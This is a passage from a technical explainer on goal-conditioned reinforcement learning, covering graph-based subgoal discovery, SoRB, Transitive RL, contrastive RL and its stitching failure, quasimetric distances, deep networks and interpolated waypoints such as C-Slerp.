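A third method gives every state a number and looks for patterns of numbers that change as little as possible from one state to the next. It uses the *graph Laplacian*, a matrix L that has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 everywhere else. If x is a list with one number per node, then

xᵀLx = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

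where the sum runs over all edges. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the smoothest patterns. The smoothest of all gives every state the same number, which is no help. The numbers in every later pattern have to add up to zero, so they must change somewhere. A change at a doorway affects a single edge, whereas a change across the middle of a room affects five.

If each room shrinks to one node, the graph is a square and the eigenvectors are easy to write down.

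| Pattern | A | B | C | D | Sum of squared differences | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B against C and D | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 8 | 2 |
| A and D against B and C | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 16 | 4 |

The second and third patterns together give each room its own pair of signs, so two numbers are enough to tell the rooms apart. On the full grid, the values are nearly constant within a room and change sharply at the doorways, where a program can place its subgoals.

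These patterns depend on the graph and not the reward, so an agent can carry them over to new tasks. In *Transfer of Task Representation in Reinforcement Learning using Policy-based Proto-value Functions*, Ferrante, Lazaric and Restelli (2008) studied such transfer in a grid world. They compared the standard eigenvectors, called proto-value functions, with a version that also depends on a policy.

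All these graph methods can go wrong if they run too early. A robot that has crossed a room once has seen a single line of cells, and every cell on that line looks like a bottleneck. Metzen (2012), in *Online Skill Discovery using Graph-based Clustering*, found that a program can avoid this by assuming that states are well connected until it has evidence otherwise.

### Graphs with learned distances

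A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so a graph of observed moves would consist of separate paths that never meet. In *Search on the Replay Buffer* (SoRB), Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) connected these paths using a learned estimate of temporal distance. SoRB first trains a goal-conditioned agent with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, so that the value of a state is minus the number of steps to the goal. The nodes of the graph are stored observations. An edge runs from one to another if the predicted distance is below a cutoff, which is needed because the estimates are reliable only at short range. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds a route, and the agent heads for the first waypoint on it. The routes go through bottlenecks such as doorways when there is no other way, even though SoRB doesn't look for them.

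In simulated houses, SoRB reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while the success of earlier methods fell quickly with distance. SoRB was also trained on 100 houses and tested in 22 new ones, with 1,000 random observations from each new house as the graph's nodes. When goals were 10 steps away, it reached almost 80% of them, while the same policy without search reached less than 20%. At 20 steps, SoRB reached 40% and the policy without search reached nearly none.

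The search depends heavily on the distances between states. Another graph-search method did worse than SoRB, and Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether its policy or its distances caused the gap. SoRB did equally well with the other method's policy, so the distances were the likely cause. The other method had learned its distances from random movement, so they did not match what its trained policy could do.

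#### One falsely short edge

In the earlier example, the robot needs 12 moves to get from room A through room B to its goal in room C. Suppose a cell in room A and one in room C look alike, and the network predicts that they are one move apart. If the first is two moves from the start and the second is three moves from the goal, the planner finds a route of 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 moves. It chooses this route over the real one, and the robot walks up to a wall. When the planner runs again from there, it chooses the same false shortcut.

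Such errors, which Eysenbach and colleagues call wormholes, do a lot of damage even when they are rare. A graph of 1,000 observations has almost a million ordered pairs, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 false edges, and a shortest-path search picks them whenever they shorten a route. SoRB reduces the problem by training several value networks and combining their predictions, since the networks are unlikely to make the same mistake. This raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away.

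In *World Model as a Graph*, Zhang, Yang and Stadie (2020) instead made the graph much smaller. Their method, L3P, trains a network to turn each goal into a vector so that the squared distance between two vectors matches the number of steps between the goals, averaged over both directions. It groups the vectors into clusters and turns the centre of each cluster back into a goal, called a *latent landmark*. In a hard ant maze, L3P used 50 landmarks, while a competing method used 400 and SoRB used tens of thousands. The landmarks are spread evenly over the maze, unlike bottleneck subgoals, which mark its narrow points.

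L3P also changes how the agent follows the plan. The agent pursues a landmark for as many steps as it expects to need, and when it plans again, it cannot choose the landmark it just pursued. This stops the agent from looping at the wall. In the ant maze, where the agent trained on episodes of 200 steps and then had to cross the whole maze, L3P was the only method that succeeded consistently. But it remained very sensitive to the distance cutoff, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues say is common to methods of this type.

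*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) adds a graph to a world model, which is a network that predicts the results of actions. The program takes every fifth frame of the training recordings as a node and links each node to the next one in the recording. It also links each node to up to ten others with similar representations. The planner looks for actions that bring the agent close to a node a few moves ahead on the shortest path to the goal. The links between similar nodes run both ways, so the graph could contain a false edge through a one-way door.

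### Transitive RL: the midpoint inside the value update

The methods above learn distances first and search afterwards. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, built the search into the learning of values. They turned the triangle inequality for values into an update rule:

- V(s, g) ← 1, if s is the goal
- V(s, g) ← γ, if the goal is one move away
- V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) × V(w, g), otherwise

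Each round can double the distance that the values cover. Starting from one-move trips, the rule can fill in values for trips of up to two moves, then four, eight and sixteen, so a 12-move trip needs four rounds. An ordinary update passes values back one move at a time, so it needs about 12 rounds, which gives errors more chances to build up.

Taking the maximum over w brings back the wormhole problem, because a single state with inflated values can be selected for many pairs. Park and colleagues therefore restrict w to states between s and g on the same recorded trajectory. They also replace the strict maximum with an asymmetric loss like HIQL's, and give more weight to short stretches, since the long ones are built from them. Performance dropped substantially when they drew w from anywhere in the data.

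The table compares success rates in percent on three very long tasks. The puzzles are versions of the game Lights Out in which a robot arm presses the buttons. "Recorded distances" means the network learns how many steps each recorded trip took.

| Task | One-step updates | Recorded distances | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| 4×5 button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 97 |
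| 4×6 button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 51 |

The midpoint rule clearly helps on the puzzles, but in the maze it does no better than copying recorded distances. With n tuned separately for each task, n-step updates also matched Transitive RL, so part of Transitive RL's benefit is that it doesn't need this tuning.

Keeping w on one trajectory is a problem when the start and goal appear only in different recordings, such as one from room A to room B and another from B to C. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that Transitive RL never computes a training target for a start in A and a goal in C. On five tasks that require stitching recordings together, it averaged 10%. Their method, GTRL, adds an ordinary one-step update, which works for any pair of start and goal, and averaged 35%. On ten standard tasks, GTRL raised the average from 55% to 73%.

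### Hidden subgoals that come in a fixed order

In some tasks, an agent succeeds only if it completes certain steps in the right order. Xu and Fekri (2024), in *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has to collect a diamond in limited time. It must first charge its battery, then pick up either a wheel or a board to cross a river. Nobody tells the robot these steps, and it finds out whether it succeeded only at the end of each attempt.

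Like McGovern and Barto, Xu and Fekri compare successes with failures, but they look for one subgoal at a time. Their program keeps only the first visit to each state and samples early states more often than late ones. It uses a contrastive loss to give high scores to states typical of successes. The top-scoring state, here the charger, becomes the next subgoal. The agent collects more trajectories that go through the charger, and the program repeats the comparison on the part of each trajectory after it. If some successes do not fit the subgoals found so far, the program looks for an alternative branch, such as the board instead of the wheel.

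In a grid world with letters as targets, this took about 18,000 trajectories, compared with 39,000 when the subgoals already found did not guide exploration. In two other environments, it took 43% and 33% fewer trajectories. The step-by-step approach matters because, on a fixed set of trajectories, later subgoals were hard to distinguish from their neighbours. The comparison finds only what correlates with success. If every successful robot happened to pass a lamp on its way to the charger, the lamp could score as high as the charger.

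### When bottlenecks are poor subgoals

Open space has no bottlenecks, but a program that ranks states by betweenness will still put some state first. In an empty room of 11 by 11 cells, the top-ranked state is the centre. Walking along one wall from corner to corner takes 10 moves, while going through the centre takes 20.

A bottleneck tied to one place also makes experience hard to reuse elsewhere, the problem CARL addresses. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) suggest defining subgoals relative to the agent, such as "the corner directly ahead" instead of "corner A".

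The most serious problem is that a graph of observed moves shows which states are connected but not how risky the connections are. Suppose the floor of the A–B doorway gives way half the time and the robot cannot climb out of the hole. The route through room B takes 12 moves and the safe route through room D takes 20. At γ = 0.99, a planner that assumes every observed move always works values the first at 0.89 and the second at 0.82, so it sends the robot through the dangerous doorway, even though the true value of that route is only 0.44. As with the teleporter, more data would not correct the mistake, and Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the transitive update has the same flaw. McGovern and Barto's older method would be less likely to choose the doorway as a subgoal, because the doorway would appear in failed trajectories as well as successful ones.

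## How contrastive learning groups states that share a trajectory

Graph search and two-level agents both depend on good estimates of how hard it is to get from one state to another. Most of the methods described so far learn these estimates by updating one estimate from another. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a classification task instead. A network receives a state, an action and several candidate later states, and has to pick the candidate that came from the same trajectory as the state and action. *Contrastive learning* is the general name for training representations to tell pairs that belong together (*positives*) from pairs that do not (*negatives*).

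Like hindsight relabelling, the method treats reached states as goals, but relabelling is its whole learning signal rather than an addition to another algorithm.

### One round of training

1. The program draws a recorded state s and the action a that the agent took there.
2. It draws a delay of k steps, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, and looks up the state g that came k steps later in the same trajectory. This state is the positive. At γ = 0.99 the average delay is 100 steps.
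3. It repeats this to fill a batch of, say, 256 pairs. For each pair, the later states of the other pairs serve as negatives. They nearly always come from other trajectories.
4. One network, φ, turns the state and action into a vector, and another, ψ, turns the later state into a vector. The inner product of the two vectors is the score, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g). The function f is called the *critic*.
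5. The program adjusts both networks so that positives score higher than negatives.
6. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a high score for the goal, and the agent then collects more data.

If the critic does not take the action as input, the inner product compares a state directly with a goal and is called the *goal similarity*. Because φ and ψ are different networks, the score for reaching B from A can differ from the score for reaching A from B, as it must when a one-way door separates them.

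For step 5, many versions use a loss called *InfoNCE*, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). If g₁ is the positive and g₂ to g_N are the negatives, the loss is

−log [ exp f(s, a, g₁) / (exp f(s, a, g₁) + … + exp f(s, a, g_N)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If the right answer scores 2 and the other three candidates score 0, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. The main version from 2022 used a simpler loss that classifies each pair separately as positive or negative. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested InfoNCE, which did better on three of their tasks.

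The policy learned best when the training goals in step 6 were random states from memory. Results were consistently poor when the goals were always states from later in the same trajectory, perhaps because such goals are easy to reach.

### Why the best score is a ratio of probabilities

Write p(g | s, a) for the probability that step 2 draws g after the agent took action a in state s, and p(g) for the probability of drawing g when the starting point is random. Suppose that one of N candidates comes from p(g | s, a), the others come from p(g), and every position is equally likely to hold the positive. If candidate i is the positive, the probability of the whole set is p(gᵢ | s, a) times the product of p(gⱼ) over all the other candidates. Dividing this by the sum of the same expression over all N positions, and cancelling the common factors, gives

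P(candidate i is the positive) = [p(gᵢ | s, a) / p(gᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(gⱼ | s, a) / p(gⱼ)]

The InfoNCE loss is lowest when the network's fractions match these probabilities. The exponential of the score must therefore be proportional to the ratio, so the best critic is

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)] + c

The term c has to be the same for all candidates in a comparison, so it cannot depend on g. It can depend on the state and action, which are fixed within each comparison, but dependence on the action would ruin the policy. Adding 5 to every score for "move left" would leave the loss unchanged, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring action would then nearly always move left.

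To prevent this, Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty that pushes c towards zero. Park and colleagues, whose agent built the cube towers, use a reversed version of the loss, in which the later state is fixed and the task is to identify which of N state-action pairs led to it. The leftover term then depends only on g, so it cannot favour one action over another.

The simpler loss, which judges pairs separately, has no leftover term at all. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. If a combination of state, action and later state turns up as a positive with frequency q₊ and as a negative with frequency q₋, training maximises

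q₊ log σ(f) + q₋ log(1 − σ(f))

where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is the predicted probability of a positive. The maximum is at σ(f) = q₊/(q₊ + q₋), which means that eᶠ = q₊/q₋, the same ratio as before.

For a given goal, p(g) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the action with the highest score is the one that makes the goal most likely. Because step 2 draws its delays with the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on, p(g | s, a) is exactly the value Q(s, a, g) defined earlier for goal-conditioned agents, which means the classifier can be used as a value function.

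However, the recordings come from an agent pursuing many different goals, so p(g | s, a) averages over all of them rather than describing an agent that is trying to reach g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round still improves the policy, up to a small error, if the critic is optimal, there are finitely many states and actions, and the program filters its examples. The filter drops examples in which the recorded actions would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. In their tests this filtering could make performance worse, so they recommend a version without it, which lacks the guarantee.

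### A worked example

Suppose the data consist of two trajectories, A-B-C and D-B-E. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out actions and uses a uniform delay instead of a geometric one. The program picks one of the four non-final states (A and B in the first trajectory, D and B in the second) and then a later state from the same trajectory.

From A, the later state is B or C with probability 1/2 each. From B, it is C in the first trajectory and E in the second, so each has probability 1/2. Over all four starting points, the later state is B with probability 1/4, and C or E with probability 3/8 each. The ratio is therefore (1/2) / (1/4) = 2 for A and B, and (1/2) / (3/8) = 4/3 for A and C.

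| Starting state | Ratio for B | Ratio for C | Ratio for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |

A ratio above 1 means a state follows this starting point more often than it follows a random one. The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio, so it is 0.69 for A and B, 0.29 for A and C, and minus infinity for A and E. A real network would give A and E a large negative score instead. Training therefore turns A's vector toward those of B and C, which share its trajectory, and away from E's.

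The zero is misleading for an agent at A that wants to reach E. The first trajectory shows how to get from A to B and the second shows how to get from B to E, so A-B-E is a possible route. Combining pieces of different trajectories is called *stitching*, and the ideal critic does not do it, because no single trajectory contains both A and E. Suppose A also had a door to a dead end, F. For reaching E, the ideal score would be minus infinity for both the move to B and the move to F, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the door to B, even though it would know how to reach E if it started at B.

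### What the learned closeness means

The score measures how likely the agent that gathered the data was to reach a state, relative to how common that state is in the data. In the example, B and C are equally likely to follow A, but B scores higher because C is more common overall. Scores for different goals therefore can't be compared directly as distances.

The score also doesn't measure the number of steps between states. A and B have the same ratio for C, although B is one step from C and A is two. Half of the trajectories that pass through B go on to E, which cancels out the advantage of being nearer to C.

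Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, tested contrastive reinforcement learning in a small grid world. In their recordings, 95% of the trajectories between two points took a long route and 5% took a short one. The method failed to find the short route because the states along the long route were the likely ones in the recordings.

Two cells on either side of a wall should get a low score if the recorded agent rarely went from one to the other, even if they are physically close. Eysenbach and colleagues tested how well the learned vectors reflect the layout of an environment with nine rooms. They fitted a linear formula that uses the vectors to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal. It made smaller errors than a formula fitted to the vectors of a standard algorithm with hindsight relabelling. The representation can evidently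 contain information about shortest paths even though the score doesn't measure path length.

An agent that keeps collecting data can partly correct for indirect routes in its earlier trajectories. As its policy improves, its recent trajectories become more direct, and the scores shift towards shorter routes. An offline agent learns only from existing recordings, so its scores continue to reflect the routes in them.

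### The first experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested contrastive reinforcement learning on simulated robot arms and mazes, with the goal given either as numbers, such as an object's coordinates, or as a camera image. When the goals were numbers, most methods could move an arm to a point in free space, but only contrastive reinforcement learning solved the hardest task, picking an object out of one bin and placing it in another. When the inputs were images, it succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, but none of the competing methods made progress on either.

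In a task with an ant in a U-shaped maze, a model that directly predicted the distribution of future states did better than every other method, including contrastive learning, probably because the goal was just a pair of coordinates. In a follow-up test on the pushing task, contrastive learning did better than this model when the goal had four or more dimensions. The learned policies could also be fragile. In one task with images, changing the object's colour lowered the success rate only from 78% to 73%, but changing the table from white to yellow lowered it to zero.

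For offline learning, Eysenbach and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for imitating the recorded actions. The method then beat all its competitors on five of six ant-maze tasks. On the two tasks with the largest maze, it scored 49% and 54%, compared with 40% and 48% for implicit Q-learning. Implicit Q-learning did not use goal relabelling in this comparison, so relabelling, rather than the contrastive loss, may explain some of the gap.

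### Remedies for the stitching failure

#### Learning from the next state

The method described so far is a *Monte Carlo* method, meaning that it learns only from what actually followed in each recording. *Temporal-difference* methods use the estimate for the next state as well. They rely on the identity

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(next state is g) + γ × E[p(g | s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that an agent aiming for E moves there from B and stays. The probability for E is then 1 from B, so the identity gives 0.9 from A, even though no recording goes from A to E.

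Zheng and colleagues built this identity into InfoNCE. One part of their loss has weight 1 − γ and treats the next state, s′, as the positive. The other part has weight γ and treats randomly drawn states as partial positives, each weighted by the critic's estimate of how likely it is to follow s′ and a′. Once the critic has learned that E follows B, state E also counts as a partial positive for A.

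Repeated updates of this kind provably lead to the correct probabilities for the policy in question. The proof assumes a finite table of states and replaces some sampled averages in the loss with exact ones, so it does not cover neural networks. In a grid world, the method stitched together Z-shaped trajectories where the Monte Carlo version failed. It also found the short route in data that were 95% detours. It needed about 6,500 recorded moves to predict future states in the grid world as well as the Monte Carlo version did with ten million. However, the algorithm is more complicated and has more settings to tune.

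#### Building in the triangle inequality

Another remedy restricts what the network can represent. A *quasimetric* is a distance that is zero only from a state to itself, is never negative, and obeys the triangle inequality, but may differ between the way there and the way back. A network can be built so that its output is always a quasimetric. One such design uses two learned functions, h and u, that turn a state x into a vector, and computes

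d(x, y) = maxᵢ max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)) + ‖u(x) − u(y)‖

Both terms obey the triangle inequality whatever the networks have learned, and the first can change when x and y swap places. If the network has learned that B is close to A and E is close to B, it cannot place E far from A. The inequality holds for all states, including those that never appear in the same recording. It does not ensure that the distances are accurate, and an error in one short distance can spread to many long ones.

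Quasimetric RL (2023) uses such a network to learn the number of steps on the shortest path. Myers, Zheng and colleagues write in *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) that this gives optimal behaviour in deterministic environments, but that it is unclear whether the learned distance still obeys the triangle inequality when transitions are random. When they corrupted the observations in a robot-arm benchmark with probability 0.1, Quasimetric RL's success rate fell sharply, while their own method's stayed high.

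#### Contrastive successor features

Myers and colleagues looked for a distance that obeys the triangle inequality in random environments as well and that contrastive learning can estimate. (Researchers call features that describe a state by what tends to follow it *successor features*.) The contrastive score with a minus sign does not qualify, because the "distance" from a state to itself is generally not zero. Their remedy is to subtract that amount. With the current state counted as a possible draw, the difference between two scores for the same goal is

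f*(g, a, g) − f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s, a)]

The awkward p(g) has dropped out. The expression on the right is the *successor distance* from s to g.

To be at g when the random stopping time comes, an agent that starts at s must first reach g, which takes T steps. From then on, it is in the same position as an agent that started at g. The ratio p(g | s) / p(g | g) is therefore the expectation of γ^T, the value that counts only the first arrival. In a deterministic environment, the successor distance is the number of steps multiplied by −log γ. When transitions are random, the triangle inequality still holds, for the same reason as with shortest routes.

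Myers and colleagues prove this both for the best policy and for any single fixed policy. Their method learns from recordings, and the distance it learns is the one under the policy that made them, so the guarantee allows stitching but does not ensure shortest paths. In the example, half the trajectories that leave B go to C. At γ = 0.9, the first-arrival value is 0.9 from A to B and 0.45 from B to E, so the value from A to E is at least 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41. Under the best policy, it would be 0.81.

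The contrastive loss still uses E as a negative for A, which pushes the two apart, but the quasimetric network prevents them from moving far apart unless one of the short distances also grows. With little data, the learned distances are likely to be a compromise between these two effects.

In a two-dimensional navigation task whose data required stitching, the method reached about 80% of random goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. Ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning, one of the methods it was compared with, started from the same features, so the gain over it comes from the change to the distance.

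The table compares success rates in percent for an ant in medium and large mazes. "Play" and "diverse" are two different sets of recordings.

| Task | Contrastive RL | Zheng and colleagues | Quasimetric RL | Myers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, play | 72.6 | 86.8 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 71.5 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 83.0 |
| Large maze, play | 48.6 | 47.0 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
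| Large maze, diverse | 54.1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 74.5 |

Learning from the next state clearly helped in the medium maze but hardly at all in the large one, where the successor distance led by at least 15 points. The last column shows the simpler of two versions that Myers and colleagues tested. They compared only small networks, and these mazes do not separate stitching from other difficulties, so the size of the lead may differ in other settings.

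#### Larger networks

Stitching may not require specialised methods. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo methods can also stitch when a neural network replaces the table. In a table, A and E remain unrelated until they appear together in the data, but a network that has learned similar vectors for similar situations may connect them without that. Larger critics reduced the performance gap between familiar and new combinations for both Monte Carlo and temporal difference methods.

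### Deeper networks

Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers, partly because earlier attempts to add more brought little benefit. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that contrastive reinforcement learning does benefit from more layers. To keep very deep networks trainable, they added shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and rescaled the signals after each layer. The agents learned from scratch, without demonstrations. The table shows how many of 1,000 time steps the agents spent near the goal.

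| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, "big" maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, "big" maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The improvement in the last row is about a thousandfold only because the shallow agent almost never reached the goal. Even with 64 layers, the humanoid spent just 6% of its time there.

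Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising gradually. The jump came at 8 layers in the ant's big maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over the maze wall. Results in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although Wang and colleagues limited the policy to 512 because its training became unstable beyond that. Training time rose from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024.

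The representation is part of the explanation. In one maze, the ant first has to walk away from the goal to get around a wall. The critic with 4 layers gave high scores to states close to the goal in a straight line, even those behind the wall, while the critic with 64 layers gave high scores along the path around the wall. A network that is too small may score states by physical nearness, which the ideal critic does not measure.

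Deeper agents also explore more of the maze and so collect better data. To separate this effect from depth's effect on learning, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helps the network use good data but cannot make up for missing data.

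Another experiment tested stitching by training the ant only on start-goal pairs at most 3 units apart, then giving it goals up to 6 units away, around a wall. With 4 layers, it reached only the nearest of the test goals, 4 units away. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest. This supports the idea that scale can partly replace special stitching methods, though the evidence comes from a single maze.

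The gains from depth depend on the algorithm and the data. Standard temporal-difference algorithms did not improve beyond 4 layers in the same tests. When contrastive learning was trained offline, on fixed recordings, performance dropped drastically between 4 and 64 layers in two of three tasks and improved slightly in the third. The experiment with the shared data suggests that this may be because an offline agent cannot use a larger network's capacity to explore. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) added artificially generated future states to the data as positives, which raised the score of offline contrastive learning from 56 to 61. The paper leaves open whether such additions would make larger networks worthwhile.

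More recent work suggests that shallower networks can get some of the benefit of depth. In *ANCRe* (2026), the network learns where to place its shortcut connections, and a 16-layer network matched or outperformed an ordinary 64-layer one in contrastive reinforcement learning. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trains on sequences of three actions rather than single actions. In the ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer network trained this way did about as well as a standard 16-layer one. With the humanoid, the sequences still helped as the networks got deeper, so they are not merely a substitute for depth.

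Neither result shows how much scale helps on much longer tasks. Park and colleagues are unsure whether larger networks and better exploration are enough for such tasks, and their own agent also computes waypoints from the contrastive representation.

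## Computing waypoints from a contrastive representation

A high-level policy is an extra network to train, and graph search needs a store of visited states. A contrastive representation can make both unnecessary if its vectors follow a simple enough distribution, because the waypoints can then be computed with a formula from the vectors for the current state and the goal. *Inference via Interpolation* (Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, 2024) derives such a formula. In its simplest case, the formula spaces the waypoints evenly along the straight line between the two vectors.

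### Why the waypoints fall on a line

An encoder, ψ, turns each state into a vector, and a learned matrix, A, turns that vector into a prediction of a later state's vector. The score for reaching g from s is −½‖Aψ(s) − ψ(g)‖², so it is high when ψ(g) is close to the prediction. Only the starting state's vector is multiplied by A, so the score can depend on direction. For example, climbing a mountain can score lower than sledding down it. Training uses a version of the InfoNCE loss and a penalty that limits the average squared length of the vectors. The constant c is that limit divided by the number of components in a vector.

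Eysenbach and colleagues assume that training reaches the ideal score, whose exponential is proportional to p(g | s) / p(g). They also assume that the vectors of all states in the data form a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with variance c in every direction. The loss gives some reason to expect this, because it pushes the vectors of unrelated states apart, and the Gaussian is the most spread-out distribution, as measured by entropy, for a given average squared length.

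Multiplying the ratio by the overall distribution of vectors gives the probability that a later vector z′ follows z:

p(z′ | z) ∝ exp(−½‖Az − z′‖²) × exp(−‖z′‖² / 2c)

The first factor is a Gaussian centered at the prediction Az, and the second is a Gaussian centered at zero. Their product is also a Gaussian, with mean Az × c/(c + 1).

A good waypoint w is likely to follow the start and likely to precede the goal. If the route taken to w does not affect what happens afterwards, its probability is proportional to p(w | z₀) × p(z_g | w), where z₀ and z_g are the vectors of the start and the goal. This is another product of Gaussians, and its mean is

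Σ(Az₀ + Aᵀz_g), with Σ⁻¹ = (c/(c + 1))AᵀA + ((c + 1)/c)I

where I is the identity matrix. If A = I and c is large, Σ is close to ½I and the mean is the midpoint, (z₀ + z_g)/2. A smaller c pulls the waypoint towards zero. At c = 1, it lies at 80% of the midpoint's distance from zero.

When A = I and c is large, the most probable plan with several waypoints is the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between neighbouring points. Suppose the start is at 0 and the goal at 12 on a line. Waypoints at 3, 6 and 9 give a sum of 36, while waypoints at 6, 8 and 10 give 48. Equal gaps always give the smallest sum, so the formula reduces to linear interpolation. The paper also gives a shortcut for the case where A is a rotation, but the shortcut applies A to the start only once, which is correct only for a single waypoint. In a longer chain, the nth waypoint needs n applications.

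Chaining can also help with stitching. In the earlier example with the trajectories A-B-C and D-B-E, the ideal critic assigns zero probability to reaching E from A, but a plan with B as its waypoint has a probability above zero because the data contain both A-B and B-E.

### The maze experiment

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the formula in a simulated two-dimensional maze. They trained the encoder on existing recordings, computed a series of waypoints for each start and goal, and matched each waypoint to the recorded state with the nearest vector. A simple controller then followed the waypoints, pushing the agent towards each one with a force proportional to its distance. Without waypoints, this controller reached nearby goals but failed at distant ones. Adding them raised its success rate on the hardest goals from 18% to 84%.

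Waypoints computed from principal components, a linear summary of the observations, did not improve the controller. Neither did waypoints from VIP, which learns vectors that reflect temporal distance. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that VIP's vectors contain much the same information as their own representation, but not in a form that makes interpolation work.

Further tests used recordings of a robot hand opening a door and using a hammer, with 39 and 46 numbers per observation. The formula estimated the states between the first and last observations of a new recording more accurately than the two other representations or direct interpolation between the observations did. These tests measured only the accuracy of the plans, and no robot tried to follow them.

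### C-Slerp: waypoints on a sphere

The 2024 method learns from existing recordings, and its user has to choose the number of waypoints in advance. Park and colleagues, whose agent built the cube towers, developed Contrastive Planning via Spherical Linear Interpolation (C-Slerp), which instead learns its representation while the agent acts and adapts the number of waypoints to each state and goal.

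In C-Slerp every vector has length 1, so all vectors lie on a sphere. The score for reaching g from s is ψ(s)ᵀRψ(g), where R is a learned rotation. This equals the dot product of Rᵀψ(s) and ψ(g), where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Rᵀψ(s) therefore predicts the direction of the agent's vector one stage later. A stage is a random wait that averages 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside, where no state has its vector. If the two vectors are at right angles, the midpoint has a length of only 0.71. Meral, Oktay and colleagues, in *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation*, describe the same problem with image generators and solve it by moving along the arc between the points. C-Slerp also uses the arc. If slerp(x, y, t) is the point a fraction t of the way along the arc from x to y, the ith of K waypoints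 is

zᵢ = (Rᵀ)ⁱ slerp(ψ(s), Rᴷ⁺¹ψ(g), i/(K + 1))

The formula first turns the goal's vector back by K + 1 stages to make it comparable with the current state's vector. It then interpolates between the two and turns the result forward by i stages. Park and colleagues derive this formula by maximising the total score between neighbouring waypoints. Once the rotations are undone, that total is a sum of cosines, which is largest when the angles between neighbours are equal. They assume the vectors are spread uniformly over the sphere. The agent also adds random noise to the waypoints, which makes its behaviour more varied.

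#### Choosing the number of waypoints

C-Slerp scores each possible K by how closely the prediction after K + 1 stages matches the goal:

ℓ_K = ψ(s)ᵀRᴷ⁺¹ψ(g)

In two dimensions, each vector can be treated as an angle. Suppose the state is at 0°, the goal is at −90° and R turns vectors by +30°. Then Rᵀ turns them by −30°, and the prediction moves 30° towards the goal at each stage.

| K | Prediction after K + 1 stages | Score | Chance of selection | Waypoints |
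|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30° | 0.5 | 0.4% | none |
| 1 | −60° | 0.87 | 17% | −45° |
| 2 | −90° | 1 | 65% | −30°, −60° |
| 3 | −120° | 0.87 | 17% | −22.5°, −45°, −67.5° |

The best choice is K = 2, because three stages of 30° lead exactly to the goal. C-Slerp draws K at random with a strong preference for high scores, so it does not always choose the K with the highest score. The percentages in the table follow from the setting Park and colleagues used.

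The score also shows how much the interpolation has to compromise between predicting forwards from the state and backwards from the goal. At K = 2, both predictions give the same waypoints. At K = 1, the forward prediction is −30°, the backward prediction is −60°, and the formula gives −45°.

The rotation R lets the representation distinguish forward from backward in time. For the return trip, from −90° to 0°, the four scores are −0.5, −0.87, −1 and −0.87, because each stage leads away from the goal. If R left every vector unchanged, the score would be the same for both directions and for every K, so the agent would have no basis for choosing the number of waypoints.

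In this example, the waypoints divide the arc evenly for every K. The real representations have 128 dimensions for the mazes and 512 for the cubes. With that many dimensions, R can rotate different planes by different angles, so the waypoints can follow a curve that leaves the shortest arc.

#### Choosing which waypoint to pursue

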